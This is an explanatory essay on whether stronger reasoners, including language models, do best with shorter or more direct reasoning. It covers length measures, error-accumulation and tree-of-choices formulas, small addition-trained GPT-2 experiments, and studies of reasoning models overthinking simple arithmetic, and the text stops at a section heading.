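# Do more capable reasoners use simpler and more direct reasoning than weaker ones?

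## What the claim says and how reasoning length is measured

A common view holds that strong reasoners, human or artificial, reach answers by shorter and more direct paths than weak ones. For example, one solver might compute 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 by adding one number at a time, getting 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and finally 28 in six steps. Another might write 1+2+3+4 = 10 and then 10+5+6+7 = 28, which takes two steps. A step is a part of the path that ends in an intermediate result, and step size is how much of the problem one step handles, which is one addition for the first solver and three for the second. For a problem of fixed size, larger steps mean fewer of them.

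Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, use this sum to explain an experiment on language models, which are programs that read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words). A model often does better on a hard question if it writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Since 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the first. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards the ones that earn reward.

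Fewer written steps, less total computation and a better line of reasoning are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Writing fewer steps does not by itself save any work. A solver who writes 1+2+3+4 = 10 still performs three additions, but the intermediate sums, 3 and 6, stay in the person's head or inside the model. A solver who notices that the numbers from 1 to 7 add up to 7×8/2 has found a better line of reasoning, because one multiplication and one halving replace six additions.

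### Four readings of the claim

"Stronger" here means more capable, that is, better at a stated set of problems. For models, size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) is only a rough stand-in for capability. With that settled, the claim can still mean any of these:

- On the same problem, the stronger reasoner takes a shorter path.
- The stronger reasoner has a shorter optimal length, the length at which it is most often right on a given kind of problem.
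- Within one reasoner, shorter attempts at a problem are more often right than longer ones.
- The stronger reasoner spends less in total, unwritten work included.

A stronger reasoner can write fewer steps than a weaker one and still do more work in total. Suppose Ada gets more seven-number sums right than Ben. She writes two lines per sum and he writes six, but each line takes her thirty seconds of silent adding and takes him only five, so her total effort is double his. If they swapped habits, Ada would write more lines than Ben but take less time. The number of steps a reasoner writes can also differ from the number that makes it most accurate. Suppose Ada is most often right with two lines and Ben with six, but her teacher makes her write out all six additions and then check each one backwards. Her optimal length is shorter than Ben's, but she writes twelve lines to his six.

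Comparisons within one person can just as easily disagree with comparisons between people. Ada, the stronger reasoner, may always write fewer lines than Ben but make more mistakes when she does the sum in one line instead of two. Or both may start again after every mistake, so that their long attempts are mostly the ones with mistakes, while a clean attempt takes Ada six lines and Ben two. Shorter attempts are then more often right for each of them, even though Ada's optimal length is longer than Ben's.

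Real models also show a split between capability and reasoning length. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on sums and three other simple tasks. On sums, every model's success rate fell roughly exponentially as the list of numbers grew, but the decay scale rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, so the large models were plainly more capable. Yet for problems of a given size, the number of tokens in a correct answer did not fall systematically as the models grew. All five had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which may have led them to write answers of similar length regardless of their size. The result therefore counts against a general rule that more capable models reason more briefly, but the pattern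 could still hold in other model families. Because larger models use more computation per token, equal token counts imply more total computation.

The claim that more capable models have shorter optimal reasoning lengths also has exceptions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports an experiment that capped the reasoning of two Qwen models on HiToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did best with a limit of 2,000. On another test of the same kind, the larger model did best at 1,000, so the optimal length depends on both the model and the task.

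### What the measures catch and miss

Token count is a poor measure of reasoning, although tokens are the easiest thing to count and the closest to what a user pays for. Different models split text into tokens differently, which is why Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, counted characters when they compared ten reasoning models. A wordy model and a confused one can also produce the same count. The count is unstable too. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that length can vary substantially between one model's attempts at the same problem, and that replacing only the first token of the reasoning can lengthen or shorten the rest. Changing one opening word hardly changes how able the model is, so some of any difference in token counts must come from habit or accident rather than ability.

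Wu and colleagues count steps instead of tokens, because a model that divides a problem more finely may use fewer tokens on each part, so the token total reveals little about how it divided the problem. But researchers define a step differently. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, treat every line of text as a step. Wu and colleagues do the same, but drop empty lines and group the line counts into bins of width five when they compare models. Feng and colleagues have another language model redraw the chain of thought as a graph and count its nodes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, count individual claims, several of which may share a sentence; stating the solution of an ordinary sudoku takes 81 claims. Step counts from two studies are therefore rarely comparable. The relationship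 between step count and success also varies by model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation between the two of 0.79 for one model and 0.219 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and only weak correlations on hard tasks for others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Response time is the usual measure of reasoning length in people. It includes the silent work that a line count leaves out, but also the time spent reading the question, hesitating and writing the answer down. A fast response may also come from long practice or from a guess. For models, response time depends heavily on the hardware and how busy it is.

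None of these measures captures directness, meaning how little of a path goes to abandoned attempts, repetition and rechecking. Feng and colleagues propose two measures that come closer. Their review ratio is the share of the text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier material without moving forward. Their failed-step fraction is the share of steps that belong to abandoned branches, so a sixteen-step chain with four steps in an abandoned branch scores 0.25. A language model labels the text for both measures, which introduces errors, although its review labels agreed with those of human annotators 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that the failed-step fraction counts only abandoned steps, so a chain that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning anything scores zero, the same as a perfect chain.

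Another measure is the share of reasoning that human annotators judge useful. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), annotators went through long chains of thought section by section, and that share averaged 73%.

### Short paths and direct paths

Berdoz and colleagues had one model, Qwen3 235B, solve the same logic puzzle twice. Both attempts succeeded. In one the inferences ran fairly straight to the solution, and in the other they scattered over many side claims. To put a number on this, Berdoz and colleagues draw an arrow from each claim to whatever the model infers from it, start with equal weight on the claims that rest on no others, and let the weight flow along the arrows. They then compute

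η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph, |C*| the number needed to state the solution, and H the entropy of the flow, which is high when the weight spreads over many claims. A value near 1 means that the flow concentrates on about as many claims as the solution needs, and a value near 0 that it spreads evenly over everything the model wrote. Across their sample η had no significant correlation with token count. A reader who knows only how long a chain is knows very little about how direct it is.

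Long reasoning can still be direct. Adding a hundred numbers one at a time takes ninety-nine steps, and that method needs all of them. For some problems, such as deciding whether one symbol makes up the majority of a string, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of reasoning tokens that grows in proportion to the size of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved nearly every instance, and its token use showed this growth. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing.

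Short reasoning can also mean that a model guessed or gave up. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tests several models on mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and some other models' failed attempts also got shorter. As the problems got harder, the models changed strategy more often per thousand tokens. Their reasoning became shorter but less direct, and the simplest explanation is that they gave up on each approach sooner.

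The choice of which answers to compare matters as much as the unit of length. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found that one small reasoning model averaged about 2,460 tokens on correct answers to competition mathematics and about 6,106 on wrong ones. Much of that gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. When Su and colleagues instead compared ten attempts at the same question, accuracy in most cases rose a little with length and then fell. They call the falling part overthinking, meaning that the model keeps reasoning after doing so has stopped improving the answer.

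### Who argues what

Wu and colleagues make the most explicit case for the claim. They report that optimal reasoning length grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks with the capability of the model, and they call the second tendency a simplicity bias. Their explanation is that every extra step brings another chance of error, while a stronger model can take larger steps. The phrase "simplicity bias" could mean that stronger models do best with shorter reasoning, or that they write shorter reasoning when left alone. Wu and colleagues tested the first meaning by steering ordinary models with worked examples of three levels of complexity and finding the length at which accuracy peaked. For the second, they rely on experiments in which reinforcement learning pushed models towards the optimal length. The conference version, *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the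 finding about optimal length but leaves the phrase "simplicity bias" out of the abstract.

Two other theoretical papers reach the same conclusion about optimal length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives it from an account of how reasoning splits a task into parts. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes it to overfitting, arguing that larger models are more prone to overfitting and that longer chains make it worse. A related but more informal idea is that better models take larger jumps from one sentence to the next. If so, their written reasoning would leave out more of the work, and a shorter text would not be evidence of less computation.

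A few years ago most of the evidence favoured longer chains. Users then got a model to reason by placing a few worked examples before the question. Fu and colleagues chose the examples with the most steps, about nine each, compared with 3.4 in the standard hand-written ones. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 48.1% to 55.4%. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more text in the prompt, they compared two prompts with seventy-two steps each. Eight examples of nine steps scored 58.5%, while twenty-four examples of three steps scored 51%. They also sampled fifty answers per question and took a vote. Counting only the longest thirty or forty answers worked better than counting all fifty, and counting only the shortest worked worse.

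Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, lengthened the worked examples without adding information. The extra steps restated the question, summed up progress so far or verified the answer, which made the examples less direct by the measures above. Accuracy still improved. The largest gain they report on GSM8K from longer examples was for GPT-3.5, which rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. Compressing the examples lowered accuracy about as much as leaving them out. By December 2024, studies of chain length unanimously favoured more steps, according to *C3oT* (2024), which itself proposed a way to shorten chains without losing accuracy.

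Later work on reasoning models found the opposite of the voting result. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), picking the shortest of several attempts at a mathematics question beat picking one at random by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, and picking the longest did markedly worse. The old and new findings need not conflict, because GPT-3 wrote a handful of lines, while reasoning models write thousands of tokens. If accuracy first rises with length and then falls, the older models' reasoning was probably still short enough for extra length to help.

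Early studies give mixed evidence on whether stronger models do best with shorter reasoning than weaker ones. Jin and colleagues found that added steps helped the weakest of their three models most, while GPT-4 didn't need them and wasn't harmed by them. This is consistent with stronger models doing best with shorter reasoning, though GPT-4 also had less room to improve. Fu and colleagues found no meaningful gain in models of 7 and 11 billion parameters, which should have improved if weak reasoners always do best with smaller steps.

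## Why a stronger reasoner could need fewer steps

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every added step is another chance to make a mistake. Someone who adds 25 numbers one at a time will rarely get any one addition wrong. But after each addition they have to write out the remaining numbers, and misreading one digit makes the answer wrong. Doing six additions at a time reduces the rounds of copying from 24 to four, but makes each round harder. A stronger reasoner can do six additions at once with little extra risk, so it gains more from taking fewer steps.

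Wu and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. In the conference version they call the approach an error-accumulation analysis.

### The formula and its best length

In their account each step consists of a sub-question, such as 2+1, and its answer. The final answer is right only if the reasoner writes every sub-question correctly and answers every one correctly. The accuracy of a chain of N steps is then

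A(N) = α[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^N

- N is the number of steps, and A(N) is the chance that the final answer is right.
- E is the chance of answering a sub-question wrongly. It depends on N, on the difficulty T (the number of additions in the whole problem) and on the capability M (the largest number of additions the model can do in one step).
- σ is the chance of writing one token of a sub-question wrongly. It grows with T, because picking out the right part of a longer problem is harder.
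- α collects everything that does not depend on N.

We get α by counting tokens. A sub-question with t additions has 2t+1 tokens: t plus signs and t+1 numbers. The N steps together cover all T additions, so the whole chain has 2T+N sub-question tokens. The 2T tokens don't depend on how finely the reasoner splits the problem, and they give α = (1 − σ)^(2T). The other N tokens give one factor of 1 − σ per step. A small α lowers the whole accuracy curve without changing the number of steps at which it peaks.

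To find the peak, Wu and colleagues assume that both error rates are linear. They set σ = T/C, where the constant C stands for the hardest task the training covers, and E = T/(NM), the step size T/N divided by M. A step half as large as M then fails half the time.

Write u for T/(NM). Taking logarithms gives

ln A = ln α + N ln(1 − σ) + N ln(1 − u)

and differentiating with respect to N gives the slope

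ln(1 − σ) + ln(1 − u) + u/(1 − u)

The slope is positive for very short chains, falls steadily as N grows and ends up negative, so accuracy has a single peak where the slope is zero. Substituting B = 1/(1 − u) turns that condition into B·e^(−B) = (1 − σ)/e. The Lambert W function, which is the inverse of w·e^w, solves equations of this kind. It has two real values here, and since B must be greater than 1, the right one is the lower branch, W₋₁. With Z = −B, the optimal length is

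N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

If σ is 1%, for example, Z is about −1.15 and N* is about 7.7 × T/M. Each step is then about 13% of the size of the largest step the model could attempt.

It follows that the optimal length N* falls as capability M rises. N* rises with difficulty T, at least while σ is no more than 0.9, the range Wu and colleagues consider. The best step size, T/N*, also rises with T, because a harder problem raises σ, so each extra step adds a greater risk of error. When σ is small, N* is roughly √(TC/2)/M, so doubling capability halves the best number of steps and quadrupling difficulty about doubles it. Wu and colleagues also use A(N) to argue that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards N*.

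The linear rule keeps the algebra simple, but it means that splitting a problem into more steps barely helps. If each of N steps fails with probability T/(NM), the expected number of failures is T/M for every N. The chance that all N steps succeed is (1 − T/(NM))^N, which never exceeds e^(−T/M), so accuracy cannot exceed α·e^(−T/M). With 24 additions and M = 16, accuracy is at most 22%, even if α is 1.

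Wu and colleagues' experiments don't fit the linear rule well. One of the small models they trained on addition got 96% of 24-addition problems right. Under the rule, that requires an M of at least about 590, but their training steps contained at most 12 additions by default. Their training losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token, don't fit the rule either. The loss on answers differed by a factor of about 10,000 between steps of one addition and steps of twelve, while the rule implies a factor of 12. Errors seem to grow much faster with step size than the rule implies.

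### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any of the papers. Three reasoners face a problem with 24 additions, and each of their steps succeeds with probability

0.99 × (1 − (T/(NM))²)

The 0.99 reflects a 1% chance of a copying slip in each step, whatever its size. The other factor makes calculation errors grow with the square of the step size. Halving a step cuts its calculation error to a quarter, so two half-size steps have less calculation error in total than one full step. The table shows the chance that all the steps succeed.

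| Capability | 4 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps | 24 steps | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 16 | 52% | 69% | 74% | 72% | 15 |
| M = 32 | 83% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 8 |
| M = 64 | 93% | 91% | 85% | 78% | 4 |

Each doubling of capability roughly halves the number of steps that works best. Each reasoner does worse with the other's number of steps, but the weak one loses more. The weak reasoner's accuracy falls from 74% to 52% when it is limited to 4 steps, while the strong one's falls from 93% to 85% when it has to take 15.

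With 24 steps, the three reasoners are only six points apart, because copying slips cause most of the failures. A teacher who makes everyone write out every addition would see little of the difference between them. The peaks are also quite flat. The weak reasoner loses only about two points by taking 24 steps instead of 15, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 5,000 attempts at each length. An experiment with a few dozen attempts per length can easily put the peak in the wrong place.

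With the same 1% slips, the linear rule gives the same pattern of lengths, at 12, 6 and 3 steps, but the accuracies are only 18%, 42% and 65%. The strong reasoner would get 62% by doing everything in one step, so splitting the problem adds three percentage points.

### Reasoning as a tree of choices

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari reach the same conclusion about capability with a different argument. They treat reasoning as a series of choices in which the model picks one of m plausible continuations at each step. The possible chains form a tree with m branches at every fork, so n steps can distinguish m^n final answers. For a given number of answers, taking fewer steps therefore means choosing among more options at each step.

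They start from the error in a single choice, which they argue grows as a power of the number of options:

error ∝ m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

D is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. More options make the task harder for two reasons. Each option gets a smaller share of the training examples, so a new input lies further from the nearest example for the same option. The options also lie closer together, so the model's output has to change faster from one to the next. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d).

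To test this, Nadgir and colleagues trained an image classifier with different numbers of categories. When each category grouped similar things, the error followed a power law in the number of categories, with an exponent of about 0.31. The error hardly changed with the number of categories when the grouping was random. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the inputs belonging to one option form a single connected region.

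Now suppose the task has Q possible answers. Choosing directly among them gives an error proportional to Q^(2/d). Choosing n times among m options gives at most n × m^(2/d), adding up the errors of the steps. Since n = ln Q / ln m, the total is

m^(2/d) × ln Q / ln m

which is smallest when ln m = d/2. The best number of branches is therefore e^(d/2), and the best depth is (2/d) ln Q. With a million possible answers and d = 3, a reasoner does best with about 4.5 options per step and 9 steps. With d = 6 it does best with about 20 options and between 4 and 5 steps. If the forks already have fewer than e^(d/2) branches, extra depth only adds error. Small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that Nadgir and colleagues trained on artificial trees showed this threshold: extra depth hurt when the forks had few branches and helped when they had many.

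Nadgir and colleagues argue that a model's internal state captures only some of the directions that matter for a task, so the formula should use a smaller effective dimension, d′, in place of d. A more capable model represents more of the problem, which raises d′ and lowers the best depth, (2/d′) ln Q. It can choose among more options at once, much as it can do more additions at once in Wu and colleagues' account.

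This last part of the argument is the least secure. Nadgir and colleagues offer it as a remark and cite Wu and colleagues' experiments as evidence, so it is not independent support. They measured the intrinsic dimension in only one model, Qwen3-32B, but testing the claim requires comparing models of different strength.

The formula also doesn't explain why a model with a larger d′ would be more accurate. With a million training examples and everything else fixed, raising d′ from 3 to 6 increases the factor D^(−1/d′) from 0.01 to 0.1 and halves the best depth, so the lowest possible error becomes five times larger. A stronger model must gain its accuracy from information that the weaker one misses, and the formula has no term for this gain.

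The two accounts also differ on what makes a problem hard. Wu and colleagues' sums keep only the last digit, so there are ten possible answers whether a sum has 12 additions or 80. If only the number of answers counts, the tree account gives both sums the same best depth, while Wu and colleagues' formula gives the longer sum a greater one. Nadgir and colleagues criticise the rival formula for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. Their own account covers only mistakes in choosing among plausible next steps, and does not apply when a model cannot tell which steps are plausible.

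### How much the assumptions decide

In Wu and colleagues' formula, capability (M) is the step size a model can manage, and much of the conclusion follows from this definition. Suppose that the chance of failing a step depends only on the ratio u of its size to M, and that every reasoner makes copying slips at the same rate. Let g(u) be the logarithm of the chance that one step succeeds. The logarithm of the overall accuracy is then N × g(u), which equals (T/M) × g(u)/u. T and M appear only in the factor T/M, so they don't affect which u is best. Every reasoner therefore has the same best ratio, and doubling M halves the best number of steps, whatever the exact shape of the error curve.

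The derivation adds to the definition by explaining why there can be a best length and why a strong reasoner can lose accuracy by writing more steps than it needs. But algebra cannot show that the models with the best test scores are the ones that can take the largest steps.

The assumption about slips matters just as much. Wu and colleagues treat σ as the same for weak and strong models because, in their addition experiments, the smallest and largest models had almost the same loss on sub-questions. That may not hold for other tasks or for models that differ more. In the worked example, suppose the reasoner with M = 32 makes copying slips on 0.25% of steps instead of 1%. Its best length rises from 8 steps to 15, the same as for the much weaker reasoner with M = 16, and its accuracy reaches 93%. If its slips were rarer still, its best path would be longer.

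Whether stronger reasoners use fewer or more steps depends on which improves faster as they get stronger, the ability to take large steps or the ability to take many steps without a mistake. In the linear formula, the two effects roughly cancel out if C grows with the square of M.

Wu and colleagues extend their result beyond linear errors to any error curve that falls and flattens as the steps get smaller, provided that stronger models have lower errors. Under these conditions, however, they prove only that a lower bound on N* falls as capability increases, so N* itself could still rise. The bound is also very loose. When σ is 1%, it implies only that a step at the best length fails at most about 86% of the time.

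The conditions above don't guarantee that a stronger reasoner does best with fewer steps. Suppose a weak reasoner's error rate per step is 0.5 × N^(−0.1) when it takes N steps, a strong one's is 0.45 × N^(−3), and both also have a 1% chance of a slip at each step. Both curves meet the conditions, and the strong reasoner is more accurate at every length. Yet the weak one does best with a single step, at about 50% accuracy, and the strong one with five, at 93%. Reasoners like this could well exist. Someone who doesn't understand an operation gains little from doing it in smaller pieces, while someone who has just learned it may gain a lot. This may partly explain why the smallest models in Fu and colleagues' tests gained nothing meaningful from longer worked examples.

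A stronger reasoner could also need fewer steps because it finds a better line of reasoning, which neither derivation covers. Wu and colleagues assume that each step has one correct sub-question, so their weak and strong reasoners follow the same route and differ only in how far they go at a time. A solver who calculates the sum from 1 to 7 as 7×8/2 takes a different route, which can be much shorter without any increase in M.

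Some tasks may also limit how much a model can shorten its reasoning. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) derives a minimum chain length for tasks with several valid continuations, assuming that a model cannot take back a token it has written. Better prediction can replace some of the sequential work if the distribution of valid continuations has enough structure, but more training does not help if they are spread widely enough. The paper attributes the harm from long chains to tasks that need little sequential work, where extra tokens go into backtracking and repeated derivations that introduce new errors. This agrees with Wu and colleagues about easy tasks but leaves less room for stronger models to shorten their reasoning on other tasks.

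### If the reasoner can repair its errors

Both derivations leave out recovery from mistakes, and neither includes a separate checking step. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. Nadgir and colleagues add up the errors of all the choices, and they leave methods that vote among several sampled answers for future work.

Wu and colleagues' main formula also treats errors as independent, which can exaggerate how much a long chain lowers accuracy. Suppose a reasoner makes errors on 2% of steps in half of the problems and on none in the other half, for an average of 1%. If each problem takes 100 steps, it gets 57% of them right. If it made errors on 1% of steps in every problem, it would get 37% right. Wu and colleagues do consider a version in which error rates vary from step to step and are related to each other. They mention that a reliable self-validation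 step could affect whether other steps are correct, and suggest that backtracking in reasoning models could be interpreted this way. But for this version they prove only that an upper bound on accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer, and accuracy itself could behave differently.

Simple arithmetic shows when checking should help. Suppose a reasoner checks each step and redoes it from scratch until it passes. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, q the chance that the check flags a wrong step, and f the chance that it flags a correct one. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is

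p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is smaller than p exactly when q is greater than f. Even a poor check therefore improves accuracy if it is more likely to flag a wrong step than a correct one, though checking adds text. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that self-checking guarantees an improvement if the check's errors stay within certain bounds. In its experiments, transformers with only a few million parameters benefited from checking their own work on multiplication and Sudoku.

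Better error correction makes a reasoner stronger, but it can raise or lower the best length, depending on which errors the reasoner catches. The reasoner with M = 32 in the worked example does best with 8 steps. If it learns to catch and correct three quarters of its copying slips, each extra step adds less risk of error, and its best length rises to 15. If it learns to catch and correct three quarters of its calculation errors instead, larger steps become safer, and its best length falls to 4. In both cases, its accuracy rises from 86% to 93%. These step counts exclude the text of the checks themselves.

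If a reasoner caught and corrected nearly every error, its accuracy would barely fall as its reasoning got longer, and only time or cost would limit the length. Stronger reasoners might still write less because they have fewer failed attempts to redo, even if they keep the same number of steps in the end as weaker ones. With a perfect check, a reasoner that fails a third of its attempts needs 1.5 attempts per step on average, while one that fails a tenth needs about 1.1.

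There is little sign so far that language models check themselves this well. In the experiments on small transformers, reinforcement learning made the models check more often, but it mainly improved shallow statistical patterns and did not reliably reduce errors in the checks. Feng and colleagues found that more review was associated with lower accuracy across their ten reasoning models. Models may review more when they are already struggling with a problem, so this doesn't show that checking causes errors.

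## What addition problems show

Addition is useful for testing the claim because an experimenter can set the exact difficulty of a sum by choosing how many numbers it contains, and can write solutions to the same sum in steps of any size. Other mathematics problems rarely allow this. Collections such as GSM8K don't supply short and long solutions to the same question, and a model told to use ten steps may pad its answer. Even mixed arithmetic is hard to divide evenly. In 1×2+3×4, both multiplications must come before the addition, and they don't combine into a single larger step as two additions do.

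### Small models that only add

Wu and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on sums with 12 to 80 additions. Brackets fix the order of the additions, and only the last digit of each result is kept, so 4+6 gives 0. For 5+(4+((2+1)+3)), a solution with one addition per step is 2+1=3, 3+3=6, 4+6=0, 5+0=5. Because the numbers stay at one digit, the last step is no harder to calculate than the first.

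The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with between five and nine layers. A layer is one round of processing that a model does before it writes each token. The models were otherwise identical and trained on the same mix of sums, with worked solutions whose steps each contained 1 to 12 additions. A marker after each question gave this number, the step size, so at test time the researchers could set it or leave out the marker and let the model choose. They tested each combination of problem length and step size on 100 questions.

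The 6-layer model's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, for sums of 16, 24 and 32 additions. The best solutions to longer sums had both more steps and more additions in each step. Deeper models did best with fewer steps. These results all agree with the formula for optimal length.

For sums of 24 additions, Wu and colleagues give one model's accuracy at five lengths:

| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
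|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

This model clearly did worse when it wrote out every addition, but it is much less clear that five steps is the best length. If each figure comes from 100 questions, as in the main tests, its standard error near the top is about two points, which is too large to tell whether five steps is better than six or eight. Five is also the shortest length in the list, so these figures show only the part of the curve where accuracy falls as steps are added. The same noise affects every optimal length in the study, so the trend across depths and difficulties is more convincing than any single value.

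If an answer is right only when every step is right, the figures imply that about 1.6% of steps failed in the 24-step solutions and about 0.8% in the 5-step ones. The one-addition steps therefore failed more often than the larger steps, although each involved less calculation. The models probably had trouble finding the right place in the sum, because these solutions don't copy out the remaining numbers. In training, the models were about three times worse at predicting the tokens of a sub-question for one-addition steps than for twelve-addition steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a similar explanation for long chains in general, attributing failures to the limits of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, rather than to the difficulty of the individual steps.

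In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a 6-layer model only on solutions of the best length for its depth and each problem's difficulty, then let it choose its own step size. On sums of 32 and 64 additions, it beat a 9-layer model trained on an even mix of lengths, with a wider gap on the longer sums. A good choice of length can thus help more than three extra layers. But the smaller model may also have benefited from more training on the best length. If the mix covers twelve step sizes evenly, a model trained only on the best one gets about twelve times as much training on it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train a third model on a single poor length.

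The models are tiny. Even the deepest has fewer layers than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, which has twelve. They only do addition. The worked solutions prescribe the order of the additions, so a model never has to find a better line of reasoning, abandon an attempt or check its work.

Using the number of layers to represent capability also favours the conclusion. The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence before it has to write something down. Adding layers therefore helps a model take larger steps but does not necessarily reduce slips, and fewer slips would favour longer solutions. The experiment shows that optimal length falls with depth in small models that do addition, but it does not show whether optimal length falls with capability in general.

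### Thirteen solutions to 2+3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked released reasoning models and ordinary models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" without prescribing a length. The reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer.

QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gave the right answer to an addition problem within 39 tokens and then wrote another 862. Its response contained 13 solutions, which included splitting the addition into smaller steps, counting imaginary objects, subtracting to check the result, setting up an equation, and converting the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to group the solutions by method, and there were only seven different methods among the 13.

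A single question is weak evidence, so the researchers also tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, alongside two ordinary models, on three sets of problems. The table shows results for the easiest set, elementary-school word problems, and the hardest, competition mathematics.

| Model | Elementary: accuracy | Elementary: tokens | Competition: accuracy | Competition: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
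| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 166 | 75.4% | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 96.3% | 213 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

The reasoning models wrote less on easier problems, but on both sets they wrote roughly 3.5 to 5 times as much as the ordinary models. They gained at most 1.5 percentage points on the elementary problems, compared with between 6 and 21 on the competition problems. They also offered slightly more solutions when the problem was easy. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of the competition set and 3.0 on the two hardest.

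Most of the later solutions were unnecessary, because in more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. That first solution usually took up less than 60% of the text. To measure the waste, Chen and colleagues divide the number of tokens up to the first right answer by the total, and count a response with no right answer as zero. The 2+3 response scores 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 41.9% on the elementary problems and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 45.9%. Both scored somewhat higher on the competition problems.

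Repetition doesn't account for all of the extra length. On the elementary problems, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution alone averaged 287 tokens, more than the complete answer of either ordinary model.

### Fifty-three models on basic arithmetic

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, including sums, division, sorting and averages. The problems are harder than 2+3. A sum, for example, has 8 to 64 numbers, each between −1000 and 1000.

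The paper reports that reasoning models average about 6,780 tokens, against 378 for standard models, and are less accurate. But in its results, these figures come from just two Microsoft models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and got 69.5% right, while the ordinary Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and got 78.9% right. In two other pairs, the reasoning model was more accurate. Phi-4-mini got 55% right with 292 tokens, and its reasoning version got 70% with 3,172. Qwen2.5-14B got 64% right with 260 tokens, and the newer Qwen3-14B got 87% with 3,608, though these two models differ in more than their reasoning training. In all three pairs, the reasoning model used more than ten times as many tokens.

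Srivastava and colleagues give the example of 846 divided by 18. Phi-4 answered in 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning took 1,456 because it kept checking after it had the answer from long division. It multiplied back, factorised both numbers and made an estimate, and each check confirmed the answer. When the researchers labelled about 5,000 responses by hand, redundant checking of this kind was the most common pattern in the long answers of Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.

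Comparing models within a family is fairer because their training is more alike, and in these comparisons the more accurate models used no fewer tokens. Qwen3's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 50% right with about 3,160 tokens, and the 14-billion-parameter model got 87% right with about 3,610. GPT-4.1 got 90% right and its smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, got 75%, yet both averaged 339 tokens. Laber and colleagues found much the same on sums. How much a model writes on problems like these seems to depend far more on its training than on its capability.

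GPT-5 looks like an exception, but very probably only because the token counts leave out its hidden reasoning. At OpenAI's "minimal" reasoning setting, it got 84% right and wrote 158 tokens on average. At the "low" setting, it got 96% right and wrote 19, too few to add up dozens of numbers. It probably did more work in total at the "low" setting, even though its visible answers were shorter.

The study also ranks models by an "Overthinking Score", which combines accuracy with brevity:

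O = 2AE/(A + E)

Here A is accuracy and E is token efficiency, which runs from 1 for the briefest model in the comparison to 0 for the wordiest. The score is useful for choosing an accurate model that uses few tokens, but it can't show whether better reasoners are briefer, because brevity itself raises the score.

### One model with thinking on and off

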